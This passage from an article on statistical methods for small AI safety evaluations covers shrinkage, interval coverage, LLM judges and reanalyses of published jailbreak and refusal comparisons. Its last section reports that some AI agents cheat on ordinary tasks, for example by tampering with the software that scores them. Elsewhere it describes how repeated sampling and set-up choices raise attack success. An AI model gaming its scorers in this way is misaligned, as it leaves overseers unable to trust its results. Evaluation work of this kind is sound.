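The James–Stein guarantee applies to total error, so individual estimates can get worse. In a simulation in *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, nine of ten true values lay between −0.81 and 1.89, and the tenth was 4. Shrinkage reduced the total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13 and improved the estimates of all nine values, but it nearly doubled the error for the tenth, from 1.08 to 2.04.

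This is a serious problem for safety tests, where the unusual case may be the one that matters. The theorem treats overestimates and underestimates of the same size as equally bad, but underestimating a dangerous cell usually does more harm than overestimating a safe one. If D really were harmful in 20% of its Swahili answers, shrinking toward the flat average would give an estimate of only 12.7%. A more extreme result would be shrunk less, because it would also increase the estimated variance between cells. With 12 harmful answers instead of 10, the weight would rise to 0.43 and the estimate to about 16%.

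Limiting how far any estimate can move gives some protection against shrinking unusual cases too much. In the baseball example, shrinkage cut Roberto Clemente's early average from 0.400 to 0.294, but he was an exceptional hitter and averaged 0.346 over the rest of the season. A limit of one standard error would have put his estimate at 0.334 and lost only about 10% of the method's overall advantage. The same limit would put D in Swahili at 15.8%.

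A heavier-tailed prior does this more gradually. It makes large departures from the average more plausible than a normal distribution does, so extreme results shrink less. Mudd and colleagues get this effect by giving each experiment its own shrinkage factor. In their replicated experiments, shrinkage reduced the average error by about a fifth with these separate factors and by 12% without them. A heavier-tailed prior probably wouldn't change the estimate for D in Swahili much, though, because its measured rate is only about two standard deviations from the average of the 16 cells.

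Reporting the raw and shrunken values together also makes an outlier harder to overlook. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports both for a randomised trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work relevant to making viruses. In the trial, 77 people had access to language models and the internet, and 76 had access to the internet alone. Four people in the first group and five in the second completed the three core tasks, so the success rate with language models was 0.79 times the rate without them (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

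The raw result is very weak evidence that language models made people less successful. But success rates were higher with language models in four of the five individual tasks. A hierarchical model that shared information across tasks put the ratio for the core sequence at 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. For a similar task outside the study, the estimate was 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that language models help. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. Other versions of the hierarchical model gave similar pooled estimates but different results for individual tasks. Reporting both the raw and pooled ratios lets readers see that the direct comparison pointed the other way, while still taking account of the evidence from the other tasks.

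For D in Swahili, the company should also read the ten harmful answers. If they all come from the same fault, such as a filter that doesn't work in Swahili, the company has less reason to expect the rate to be close to the average.

### Priors when there are few groups

Four models give very little information about how much models vary in general. The standard deviation of the four overall rates in the invented pilot is 4.0 points. Even if sampling error were zero, the 95% interval for the standard deviation in a wider population of models would run from 2.2 to 14.8 points. The results of the two formulas for estimating the weight also differ more with so few groups. For the model averages, subtracting the variances gave 0.72, but the James–Stein formula gives 0.91. Using the James–Stein weights for both model and language would raise the estimate for D in Swahili from 16% to about 18%.

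A Bayesian model needs a prior for each standard deviation, and this prior can outweigh the data when there are only a few groups. In their first example, Luettgau and colleagues use a prior that puts about 95% of its probability on a between-domain standard deviation below 0.2 in log-odds. Coding and reasoning differed by about 1.8, but the prior hardly affected the results because there were thousands of answers. In a pilot with 50 items per cell, a standard deviation of 0.2 between cells would shrink D's Swahili rate to about 11%, and 0.1 would shrink it to about 10%.

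A prior that looks neutral can also have a large effect. One comparison method in the study by Llewellyn and colleagues gave each prompt a separate rate and treated all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely beforehand. For a set of attacks with a raw success rate of 4%, this raised the estimate to 7%, because the prior was centred on 50% and each prompt had only 25 runs.

Uppadhyay and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem. They let the effect of tokenization vary between models, but because they have only seven models, the prior shrinks those differences heavily. They say more models would help.

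Luettgau and colleagues reply that a prior at least makes assumptions explicit, so others can challenge them. They recommend simulating results from the prior before fitting the model, to check that the prior doesn't rule out plausible outcomes. Analysts can also repeat the calculation with several priors. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) builds this in by combining partial pooling with imprecise probability, which reports a range of answers instead of relying on one exact prior.

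The best remedy is a prior based on relevant earlier data. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) suggests using results from an older version of a model to help evaluate a new one. Such a prior could mislead a safety team if the update changed the model's behaviour, and whether it did is often what the team wants to find out. The paper also proves that when every model has the same number of trials, giving each a uniform prior produces the same ranking as the average score, so using Bayesian methods doesn't by itself correct a misleading ranking.

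### Deciding on the probability of exceeding a limit

A single estimate is a poor basis for a decision when it falls close to a limit. Luettgau and colleagues point out that, with a safety threshold of 25%, scores of 24.9% and 25.1% should cause about the same concern. With a posterior distribution, the company can calculate the probability that the true rate exceeds the limit. The table shows the probabilities for D in Swahili with a limit of 15%, taking the estimated variances as exact.

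| What the analyst assumes in the invented pilot | Estimate for D in Swahili | Probability that the true rate exceeds 15% |
|---|---|---|
| The other cells provide no information | 20% | 87% |
| All 16 cells are alike | 13% | 17% |
| Models have something in common, and so do languages | 16% | 68% |

These probabilities are easier to use than a significance test. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents a toolkit built on conventional methods, acknowledges that they are closer to what people already take confidence intervals to mean. But they are only as reliable as their assumptions. For instance, correcting for the uncertainty in the weight raises the 17% to about 27%.

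The company can still make a decision without knowing which assumption is right. Suppose a Swahili filter is cheap enough that the company would add it for even a 10% chance that the rate exceeds 15%. All three probabilities are high enough to justify adding it. But if the company would abandon the Swahili launch only when that chance is above 50%, the assumptions lead to different decisions, and it should test that cell further before choosing.

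Luettgau and colleagues suggest a similar but less reliable shortcut for comparing models, which treats two models as equivalent if the credible interval for one lies inside the interval for the other. In a small pilot, an interval can be wide enough to contain almost any other model's, so two models can be judged equivalent just because there is little data. It is safer to calculate the probability that the difference between the models falls within a margin chosen in advance.

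## Simulations and experiments on small test sets

Methods for small samples rely on approximations that can fail without anyone noticing, because nobody knows a real model's true harm rate. Simulations avoid this problem because the researcher chooses the true rate. The researcher then generates thousands of artificial tests from that rate and counts how often a method gives the right answer.

### How often intervals contain the true rate

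Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 100%. For each rate, they generated 200 artificial tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), which made 80,000 tests in total. They measured each method's coverage, the share of its intervals that contained the true rate.

With 100 items, the textbook 95% normal interval contained the true success rate only 92.5% of the time. An exact calculation for the same set-up gives about 87% with 30 items, 77% with 10 and 50% with 3. Much of the shortfall comes from tests in which the answers are all successes or all failures. The estimated standard error is then zero, and the interval shrinks to a single point.

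Two alternatives had close to the right coverage at every size: a Bayesian interval that treats all rates as equally likely beforehand, and the Wilson interval, published in 1927. The Wilson interval includes each possible true rate that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from that possible rate. In the invented pilot, model A gave one harmful answer to 50 French prompts. The Wilson interval for that result runs from 0.4% to 10.5%, and the Bayesian one from 0.5% to 10.4%. Both upper ends are close to the exact interval's 10.7%, whereas the normal interval stops at 5.9%.

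Bowyer and colleagues prefer these two intervals to the exact interval, which is usually wider than necessary. But their simulation spreads the true rates evenly, whereas harm rates are mostly low. If the true harm rate is 1% and a test has 50 items, the normal interval contains it only 39% of the time, the Wilson interval 91% and the exact interval 99%. The exact interval is therefore safer for rare harms.

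They also simulated tests with related questions, giving each group of questions its own success rate. In small samples, intervals based on the clustered standard errors that Miller recommends contained the true value less often than stated. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups reached the stated coverage. When they concentrated the true rates around 17% or 83% but kept the uniform prior, the Bayesian intervals for a single model became too wide, though the problem shrank quickly as they added questions.

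### Tests with fewer than 100 items

Ian Arawjo ran a broader set of simulations for *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*. More than half of the true rates were at most 10% or at least 90%, which makes the results more relevant to safety tests. The table shows the coverage of 95% intervals for a single rate.

| Method | 15 items | 30 items | 50 items | 80 items | 100 items | Worst case |
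|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.1% | 80.3% | 87.5% | 90.1% | 91.3% | 16.6% |
| Bootstrap | 69.4% | 79.7% | 87.8% | 90.4% | 91.4% | 16.6% |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 95.9% | 95.2% | 96.0% | 94.6% | 90.8% |

The exact interval had coverage of 97.6% overall and never fell below 95%, but it was about 10% wider than the Wilson interval.

The bootstrap draws many new samples, with replacement, from the test's answers and uses the spread of the resulting rates as the interval. It is popular because it seems to avoid assumptions. But if none of 50 answers is harmful, no new sample will contain a harmful answer either, so the interval has zero width. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for tests with fewer than 100 items.

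The bootstrap did even worse at comparing two models on the same items, with coverage of 63% at 15 items and 89% at 100. For these comparisons, Arawjo recommends an interval by Bonett and Price, which adds one imaginary item to each of the two kinds of disagreement before applying a normal-approximation formula. Its coverage was 99% at 15 items and 97% at 100, and its worst case was slightly better than that of the Bayesian method Bowyer and colleagues recommend.

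Suppose the invented pilot's English results include one prompt on which only A failed and five on which only D failed. The Bonett–Price interval for the difference runs from D being 3 percentage points less harmful than A to 18 points more harmful. This agrees with the earlier significance test, which found no clear difference.

Arawjo also tried the methods on real results. A small language model sorted 120 customer-support tickets using eight prompts, and Arawjo repeatedly drew random samples of the tickets. Choosing the prompt that scored highest on 20 tickets meant picking the wrong one 43% of the time. Bonett–Price intervals, adjusted for the 28 possible comparisons between prompts, ruled out the worst prompt in 3% of draws of 20 tickets and 97% of draws of 80. They never ruled out the best prompt in 1,500 draws. Adjusted bootstrap intervals separated the prompts more readily, but at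 least one of the 28 intervals missed the true difference about 90% of the time.

Arawjo's software doesn't report statistics for tests with fewer than 15 items. This minimum is a judgement informed by the simulations, and meeting it doesn't make a test informative. If all 15 answers are harmless, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is still 18%.

### When a judge agrees with people but still misleads

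All of these simulations treat the verdicts as correct. But researchers often have a language model grade the answers, show that it agrees well with people on a small sample, and then run a significance test on all its scores. Arawjo simulated this procedure with biased model graders comparing equally good systems, and found that it often reported differences that did not exist.

For scores on a five-point scale, false positives were most common when agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90 on several standard measures, a level often called "almost perfect". For yes-or-no verdicts, which are more common in safety tests, higher agreement reduced the risk of false positives. But even when Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was 0.81, the false-positive rate could reach about 37%.

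High agreement doesn't rule out the kind of false gap that Chouldechova and colleagues described. In an invented example, two models each give harmful answers 10% of the time. The judge flags every harmful answer, but it also wrongly flags 2% of the first model's harmless answers and 6% of the second's, perhaps because the second has a blunter style. Kappa is about 0.83, but the measured harm rates average 11.8% and 15.4%. The difference would be statistically significant about 8% of the time with 50 answers per model and about 65% of the time with 1,000, because a larger sample makes the judge's bias easier to detect.

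Six language models graded 860 real student essays on four topics, and their average scores agreed fairly well with people's (weighted kappa of 0.66). The models' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but scores from trained human raters didn't (p = 0.47). When Arawjo corrected the models' scores using 30 human grades per topic, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). Across 300 random choices of which essays people graded, the corrected test gave a false positive 5% of the time, as it should.

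### Correcting the judge with human labels

Arawjo's correction uses prediction-powered inference, a method introduced in 2023 that combines many verdicts from a judge with a few from people. In another invented example, a judge grades 1,000 of a model's answers and flags 18% as harmful. People and the judge then both grade another 100 answers, chosen at random from the same source. People find 14 harmful answers. The judge flags 12 of those and 7 harmless ones, 19 in all, so its estimated bias is 5 percentage points. Subtracting those 5 points from 18% gives a corrected harm rate of 13%.

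The final interval has to include the uncertainty in the bias. The judge's rate on the 1,000 answers has a variance of 0.18 × 0.82/1,000, or 0.00015. The bias is the average of 100 differences between the two verdicts, which are +1 for seven answers, −1 for two and 0 for the rest. The differences have a variance of 0.09 − 0.05², or 0.0875, so their average has a variance of 0.00088. Adding the two variances gives a standard error of 3.2 points and a 95% interval from 6.7% to 19.3%. The judge's scores alone would give 15.6% to 20.4%, which is narrower but excludes the rate that people found.

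The 100 human labels alone give an interval from 7.2% to 20.8%, so the simple correction has added little precision. A refinement gives the judge a weight λ:

corrected rate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the labelled set).

At λ = 1, this is the simple correction, and at λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The weight that gives the smallest variance here is about 0.55. It produces an estimate of 13.4% and an interval from 8.3% to 18.6%, about as precise as 175 human labels. In general, if people label n of N answers and their verdicts have correlation ρ with the judge's, the effective number of human labels is

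n/[1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)].

Arawjo's simulations suggest that a judge is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4, where it helps as much as adding roughly 50% more human labels. Below 0.2, the gain is too small to justify the effort. Arawjo recommends 30 or more human labels per system and treats 15 as the minimum. People must label a random sample, and the developer must tune the judge on other answers, because a judge tuned on the labelled sample would look more accurate than it is.

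This works less well for rare harms. If 1% of answers are harmful, a random sample of 30 has a 74% chance of containing none, and the company then learns nothing about how many harmful answers the judge misses. If people and the judge agree on all 30, the basic correction treats the judge as perfect, although its error rate could still be as high as 9.5%. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary items for each system, one false alarm and one missed harm, so that the calculation includes some uncertainty about the judge's errors. This is a sensible safeguard, but finding the missed harms still takes more human labels.

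### Choosing a small subset of a large benchmark

The small tests discussed so far use a random sample of items. A carefully chosen set could do better, because many items in a large benchmark are nearly redundant. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024), the best-known early example, chose 100 questions from the knowledge test MMLU, less than 1% of the total. Using only these, it estimated models' scores on the full test with an average error of under 2 percentage points. For a model that answers half of the questions correctly, a random sample would need about 400 questions to be as accurate.

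The method starts with a table of which earlier models answered which questions correctly. According to *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026), which reran the procedure on other data, a clustering algorithm then sorts the questions into 100 groups, each made up of questions that the same earlier models tended to get right. The question closest to the centre of each group becomes its anchor, weighted by the group's share of all the questions. If three groups contained 60%, 30% and 10% of the questions and a new model got only the first and third anchors right, its estimated score would be 70%.

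*tinyBenchmarks* also uses item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. In its basic form, the probability that a model with ability θ answers a question correctly is

1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

where b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. Researchers estimate a and b from earlier models' answers. They then estimate a new model's θ from the anchors alone and use it to predict the answers to the questions they skipped.

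An average error of 2 points is small for a model that scores 70%, but too large to distinguish a 1% harm rate from a 3% one. The error is also measured only against the score on the full benchmark, not against performance on similar questions outside it. According to *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), earlier studies often tested predictions on a set that included the questions used to make them, so a method automatically became perfect once it had seen them all. That paper tests predictions on separate questions instead.

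Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, measured how far apart two models' scores on a full benchmark must be for a subset of its questions to rank them correctly at least 80% of the time. With 10 questions from MMLU, the models had to be 12.5 points apart if *tinyBenchmarks* selected the questions and 20 points apart if they were sampled at random. With 500 questions, both methods needed a gap of only 2 points. Across the larger benchmarks, random sampling became competitive at about 250 questions.

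Companies often choose between models with similar scores, which small subsets rank poorly. Among 32 models of about the same size, 51% of the pairs were too close for any method to rank reliably with 25 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Careful question selection is therefore most useful for a rough first comparison. The results did, however, carry over to new questions when Yauney and colleagues chose subsets from one half of a benchmark and used them to rank models on the other half, where they did almost as well.

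### When new models behave differently

Yauney and colleagues randomly split their models into those used to choose the questions and those tested, so the two groups were similar. A company usually faces a harder problem, because it wants to evaluate a new model using questions chosen from older models' results.

Suppose no earlier model failed on any of 200 prompts about a certain kind of fraud. The clustering algorithm would probably put these prompts in one group with a single anchor. If a new model gave harmful answers to 20 of them, the anchor would most likely be one of the other 180, and the test would miss the problem. If the anchor were one of the 20, the estimated rate of harmful answers would be far too high.

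Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, reviewed 119 papers on shortening benchmarks. They report that when new models are much stronger than old ones, methods based on the old models' results may lose their advantage, and random sampling can remain competitive. They recommend checking any method on models that were not used to build it.

Two recent studies did this using release dates, although both predicted scores on whole benchmarks rather than on individual questions. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicted scores for 27 newly released models using only models released earlier. Adding a few of the new model's own scores improved the predictions more than adding older models to the data did. Old results are therefore useful alongside tests of a new model, but they are a poor replacement for those tests.

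*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) found that a method can look better at predicting new models' scores than it is. New models may score higher than old ones on everything, and a method can get credit just for picking up that general shift. On one collection of benchmarks, the method that seemed to predict new models best was no longer the best when the researchers measured errors against the new models' own average. A safety team could be similarly misled by a method that predicted that new models were safer overall but couldn't tell which of them were still dangerous.

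### Choosing each item as the test goes on

Adaptive testing chooses the next question based on the answers so far. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) applies this idea, which comes from computerised exams, to language models. After each answer, it updates its estimate of the model's ability and selects the question with the most Fisher information, a measure of how much the next answer should sharpen that estimate. If P is the predicted probability of a correct answer, the information is

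a²P(1 − P).

A question provides the most information when the model has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, so strong models get hard questions and weak models get easy ones. For two questions with the same discrimination, one with a 50% chance of a correct answer provides about 25 times as much information as one with a 99% chance. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) also stops the test once the estimate is precise enough.

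Ling and colleagues point out that adaptive testing takes longer, because each question can be chosen only after earlier answers are in, and that it gives different models different questions, which makes comparisons harder to check. Evaluators also have to adjust the share of correct answers before using it to estimate the score on the full benchmark.

### Safety tests with rare failures

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied these methods to six safety benchmarks, using results from 29 to 82 models on each. They repeatedly set aside 10 models, fitted the item-response model to the others, and checked whether a few items could reproduce the ranking of those 10 on the full benchmark. They counted a rank correlation above 0.90 as success. Where adaptive testing reached that level, it needed at most a fifth of the items.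 On AIR-Bench 2024, it needed roughly 6 of 5,694. Using the same fixed subset for every model reduced the number of items by a similar amount.

This is good evidence that many safety items are redundant for ranking models. But two rankings of 10 models can have a correlation of 0.90 when one swaps the first model with the third and the eighth with the tenth. That is too imprecise for a company choosing between the two safest models. A correct ranking also doesn't show whether the safest model is below the company's ceiling. And because Spagliardi and colleagues set aside models at random, their results don't show how well the method would work on a new generation of models.

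They also report that ability estimates can separate models whose safety scores are close to 100%. On a set of 1,000 red-teaming prompts, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Much of this difference is already visible in the raw counts, since a score of 95.7% means 43 harmful answers and a score of 99.9% means 1. The new scale makes the gap easier to see, but distinguishing a model with 1 failure from one with 2 or 3 is still mostly guesswork.

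The rule for building the fixed subsets is a bigger problem for rare failures. It discards items whose results hardly vary between models. With fewer than 100 models, these are exactly the items on which every model got the same verdict. An item that no earlier model failed can't help rank those models, but it may reveal a new model's unusual weakness. Spagliardi and colleagues knew of no earlier work that used item-level methods of this kind to make safety testing cheaper, and their study doesn't test whether a small subset can estimate a low harm rate.

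A team can concentrate on risky items and still estimate the overall harm rate if it gives every item a known chance of selection and weights each failure by the inverse of that chance. Ling and colleagues describe several methods that use such weights. Suppose 100 prompts in a set of 1,000 look risky. The team tests each of those with probability 50% and each of the other 900 with probability 5%, so it expects to run 95 tests. If it finds 5 harmful answers among the risky prompts and 1 among the rest, it counts each of the 5 twice and the other one 20 times, which gives an estimate of 30 harmful answers in 1,000, or 3%. Two-thirds of that estimate comes from a single answer, and if the team had not tested that prompt, the estimate would have been 1%.

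## Reanalyses of published safety comparisons

When a developer says that a new model is safer than its predecessor, the developer means that it scored better on tests that someone built, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026). Other researchers can sometimes recalculate such comparisons from the published figures or rerun the tests. Several well-known results have turned out weaker than they looked, some because the test was too small and others because of problems that more prompts wouldn't fix.

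### OpenAI's comparison of o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet

In 2024, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that o1, a model that reasons before it answers, complied with fewer harmful requests than existing models and also refused fewer safe ones.

In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) checked whether the public tests alone supported this claim. They compared o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT and the 250 safe requests in XSTest. The table shows how often each model responded correctly.

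| Test | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, automated scoring | 274 of 313 (87.5%) | 247 of 313 (78.9%) | 0.004 |
| StrongREJECT, human scoring | 92% | 90% | 0.38 |
| XSTest | 232 of 250 (92.8%) | 222 of 250 (88.8%) | 0.12 |

A claim that one model is better on both measures requires both differences to be significant, and the XSTest difference isn't. Its 95% interval runs from Claude being 1 point better to o1 being 9 points better. At these rates, detecting a true four-point difference with 80% power would take about 820 independent prompts per model.

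Switching to human scoring weakened the claim more. Going by the rounded percentages, people counted about 25 failures for o1 and 31 for Claude, while the automated judge counted 39 and 66. The judge therefore counted about 14 more failures than people did for o1 and 35 more for Claude, a difference that accounts for most of the apparent gap between the models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a similar case, in which two judges often mistook one kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made that mistake with other models.

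Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used automated judges on about 5.3 million responses from 25 models under ten kinds of attack. They used each judge to calculate the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests on which an attack gets the model to comply. The two judges' rates differed by up to 25 percentage points for particular attacks and up to 24 points for particular models. Because the gap varied between models, the choice of judge can change how the models rank. The responses had no human labels, so the researchers couldn't tell which judge was more accurate.

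The o1 reanalysis is itself uncertain because Beyer and colleagues estimated the counts by measuring pixels in a published figure. Their estimates for o1 agree well with a table in OpenAI's paper, but a small error in Claude's count would matter. If Claude had answered 218 of the XSTest prompts correctly instead of 222, the p-value would be about 0.04.

They also used unpaired tests, although both models answered the same prompts. On XSTest, o1 wrongly refused 18 prompts and Claude 28. The p-value from an exact paired test would be 0.002 if Claude refused all 18 prompts that o1 refused, and 0.18 if it refused none of them. The difference would be significant if Claude refused at least 13 of the 18. On StrongREJECT, the automated result is significant whatever the overlap, but the human-scored result would be significant only if Claude failed on every prompt that o1 failed on.

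Beyer and colleagues say that OpenAI's findings as a whole "remain sound and well-supported", but only because the company also ran larger internal tests. The claim about o1 therefore still stands, but it now depends on data that outsiders can't check.

### Success rates that measure different things

A significance test is useful only if the two numbers it compares measure the same kind of thing. Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The underlying quantities must be comparable (conceptual coherence), and each measured rate must be a sound estimate of its quantity (measurement validity). The underlying quantity depends partly on how testers combine the results of repeated attempts.

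The published comparison of 89% with 31%, described earlier, is flawed because the first figure counts the best of 392 responses to each request and the second counts a single response. This is like comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one, which would make the new drug look better even if the two were equally good.

Let p_i be the probability that one response to request i is harmful. A test with a single response per request estimates the average of p_i. A test that counts the best of K responses estimates the average of

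1 − (1 − p_i)^K.

These two averages can differ greatly. If a fifth of requests always get a harmful response and the rest never do, both rates are 20%, however large K is. If instead every request gets a harmful response a fifth of the time, the single-response rate is still 20%, but the best-of-49 rate is almost 100%.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in real models. They repeated part of the original study on two Llama 2 models, using 100 requests, 49 combinations of sampling settings and 49 responses for each combination. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 success rate rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, but others went from almost no chance of success to a small chance, which is enough to produce a success when there are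 49 attempts. The result partly contradicts the original study's claim that certain settings make a model more vulnerable to a single attempt.

Chouldechova and colleagues take their example of poor measurement validity from a different study, which tested 160 supposedly harmful requests, ten in each of 16 categories. The study reported that attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 succeeded more than 80% of the time in the category of political activities, despite OpenAI's ban on such uses. They read the ten requests in that category and judged that complying with one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, complying with two clearly wouldn't, and seven were borderline. If only clear violations count, the evidence for that category comes from a single request.

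Models complied with 31% to 52% of the 160 requests even when the testers used no attack. Many of the requests were probably harmless, so the totals alone could make the models look more unsafe than they were. A team can catch this problem in a pilot by reading the prompts, which takes an hour or two for a set of this size.

### Differences caused by the test software

Two teams can also get different results from the same model, prompts and attack because they set up the software differently. Beyer and colleagues ran one automated attack against Llama 3.1 8B on 100 prompts, using several set-ups that a careful researcher might choose. The attack succeeded on 77% of prompts in their reference set-up. Formatting the conversation with another standard template raised this to 85%, storing the model's weights at lower precision reduced it to 71%, and leaving out the system prompt reduced it to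 47%.

The range from 71% to 85% across five set-ups, all with a system prompt, is weaker evidence that the set-ups differ than it seems. If all five had the same true rate and the results were independent, their scores would span at least 14 points about 13% of the time. Chance differences were probably smaller than this calculation implies, because every set-up used the same 100 prompts, but the published totals are not enough to show whether the range is due to chance. The drop to 47% is much too large to be chance, as is the rise from 63% to 91% in a separate experiment on Llama 2 7B after the software's handling of one formatting character was corrected.

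If two papers test different models, a gap of 10 or 15 points between the models could come entirely from differences in the papers' software, however many prompts each paper uses. A company that runs its own pilot can avoid most of this problem by testing every model with the same software. It still has to check the template for each model, because a format that suits one may be wrong for another.

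### A parallel from mathematical reasoning

The best-documented reanalysis of this kind concerns mathematics rather than safety. In the GSM-Symbolic study, Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 school-level problems from a public test and made 50 variants of each by changing the names and numbers. They tested 25 models, found that scores consistently fell on the variants, and suggested that the models weren't really reasoning.

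Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models. Because variants of the same problem aren't independent, the researchers used a hierarchical model that gave each problem its own difficulty and calculated p-values by repeatedly resampling whole problems. The drop was significant at the 5% level for 8 of the 20 models. After a Holm correction for testing 20 models, it was significant only for phi-2, whose score fell from 60% to 40%.

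Długosz and colleagues conclude that the effect is far less common than the original study implied, but their results don't quite support this. Scores fell for 19 of the 20 models, and the average change across all 20 was a drop of 5.3 points. Eight models showed a significant change, when only about one would be expected to if there were no effect. Each model's original score comes from only 100 problems, so a five-point drop is hard to detect in any one model.

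The 19 drops aren't 19 independent pieces of evidence either, since all the models answered the same problems. If the original versions happened to be slightly easier than their variants, nearly all the models would do worse on the variants. This seems to explain part of the drop, because Długosz and colleagues found that the variants contain larger numbers, contrary to the original study. After they controlled for number size, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models. Phi-2's drop disappeared when the model could write a short program to do the arithmetic.

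The decline on these variants therefore seems real, but it is weak evidence about reasoning. Results can also depend heavily on the set-up. In the retest, scores on the 100 original problems differed by up to 22 points from the published scores for models with the same names, possibly because developers had updated the model files or the prompts differed slightly. A more conventional way of calculating the p-values also gave a count of ten instead of eight. All 20 models are fairly old and have fewer than 30 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to newer or larger ones.

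### Whether safety tests agree on a ranking

If several safety tests measure the same property, they should rank models in roughly the same order. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) ran four sets of safety tests and one test of social bias on 26 small models with 124 million to 4 billion parameters. On the safety tests, harmful answers scored 0, ambiguous answers 0.5, and safe answers 1. The rankings varied considerably from test to test.

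Shaik and colleagues published scores for three of the tests, from which we can calculate rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The correlation is about 0.7 between AIR-Bench and HarmBench, 0.6 between SALAD-Bench and HarmBench, and only 0.3 between AIR-Bench and SALAD-Bench. AIR-Bench and SALAD-Bench are the largest tests, with 5,694 and 21,318 prompts, so small samples can't be the main reason they disagree. Scoring may be part of the reason, because SALAD-Bench used a different judge and the researchers converted its scores into the three labels using cut-offs that varied between models.

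Ambiguous answers cause much of the instability. On HarmBench, the judge labelled 86% of the answers from GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, as ambiguous, 1% as harmful and 13% as clear refusals. Llama 3.2 3B gave 22% harmful answers and 59% refusals. GPT-2 Small therefore has the higher share of safe answers if ambiguous ones count as safe (99% to 78%), but Llama does if they count as harmful (59% to 13%). Shaik and colleagues found that ambiguous labels were more common when answers were incoherent or off topic, so a model can avoid a bad score because it is too weak to give a useful answer.

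For 16 of the models, the HarmBench ranking depended on the treatment of ambiguous answers. Across several reasonable ways of treating them, the average model's position varied by 7.4 places with GPT-4o as the judge and by 4.5 with a Llama model as the judge. On Simple Safety Tests, a set of only 100 short and obviously unsafe requests, the average model moved by about one place or less.

Simple Safety Tests, the smallest test with 100 prompts, was therefore the least sensitive to this choice, but that doesn't make it the most accurate. The two judges contradicted each other, one calling an answer harmful and the other calling it safe, on 11% of its answers and only 4% of those to HarmBench. Such a small test also has a large sampling error. Shaik and colleagues recommend reporting the share of ambiguous answers separately, which would let readers see when a ranking depends on them. The problem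 is probably less serious for larger models, which gave far fewer ambiguous answers on AIR-Bench.

### How precise 25 scenarios can be

The number of scenarios matters for current comparisons too. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the software that scores them. The reported rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. It was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

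Faisal reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. If each scenario had one variant, each model would have 125 runs and every rate would be a multiple of 0.8%. But the tracker gives 1.1% for another model, GPT-6.2 Sol, so some scenarios probably have more than one variant, which leaves the total number of runs unclear.

The number of scenarios matters more than the number of runs for predicting how a model behaves on other tasks. The table shows approximate 95% Wilson intervals under two extreme assumptions. The first is that the 125 runs are independent. The second is that a model either always or never cheats in a given scenario, so repeating a scenario adds no information.

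| Reported cheating rate | 125 independent runs | 25 all-or-nothing scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.1% to 4.4% | not possible |
| 8.0% | 4% to 14% | 2% to 25% |
| 18.6% | 13% to 26% | 8% to 38% |
| 62.8% | 54% to 71% | 43% to 79% |

The truth probably lies between these two extremes, and the rates for individual scenarios would show where. Even the wider intervals may be too narrow, because the 25 scenarios share only 11 environments, and scenarios in the same environment may be similar.

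Astra's 0.8% rate means it cheated only some of the time in at least one scenario, since cheating every time in just one of the 25 would give 4%. The rate could come from a single scenario in which Astra cheated a fifth of the time. In that case, the exact 95% interval for the share of similar scenarios in which it would cheat at least occasionally runs from 0.1% to 20%. The low rate is good evidence that Astra seldom cheats in these 25 scenarios, but much weaker evidence about the range of situations in which it might cheat.

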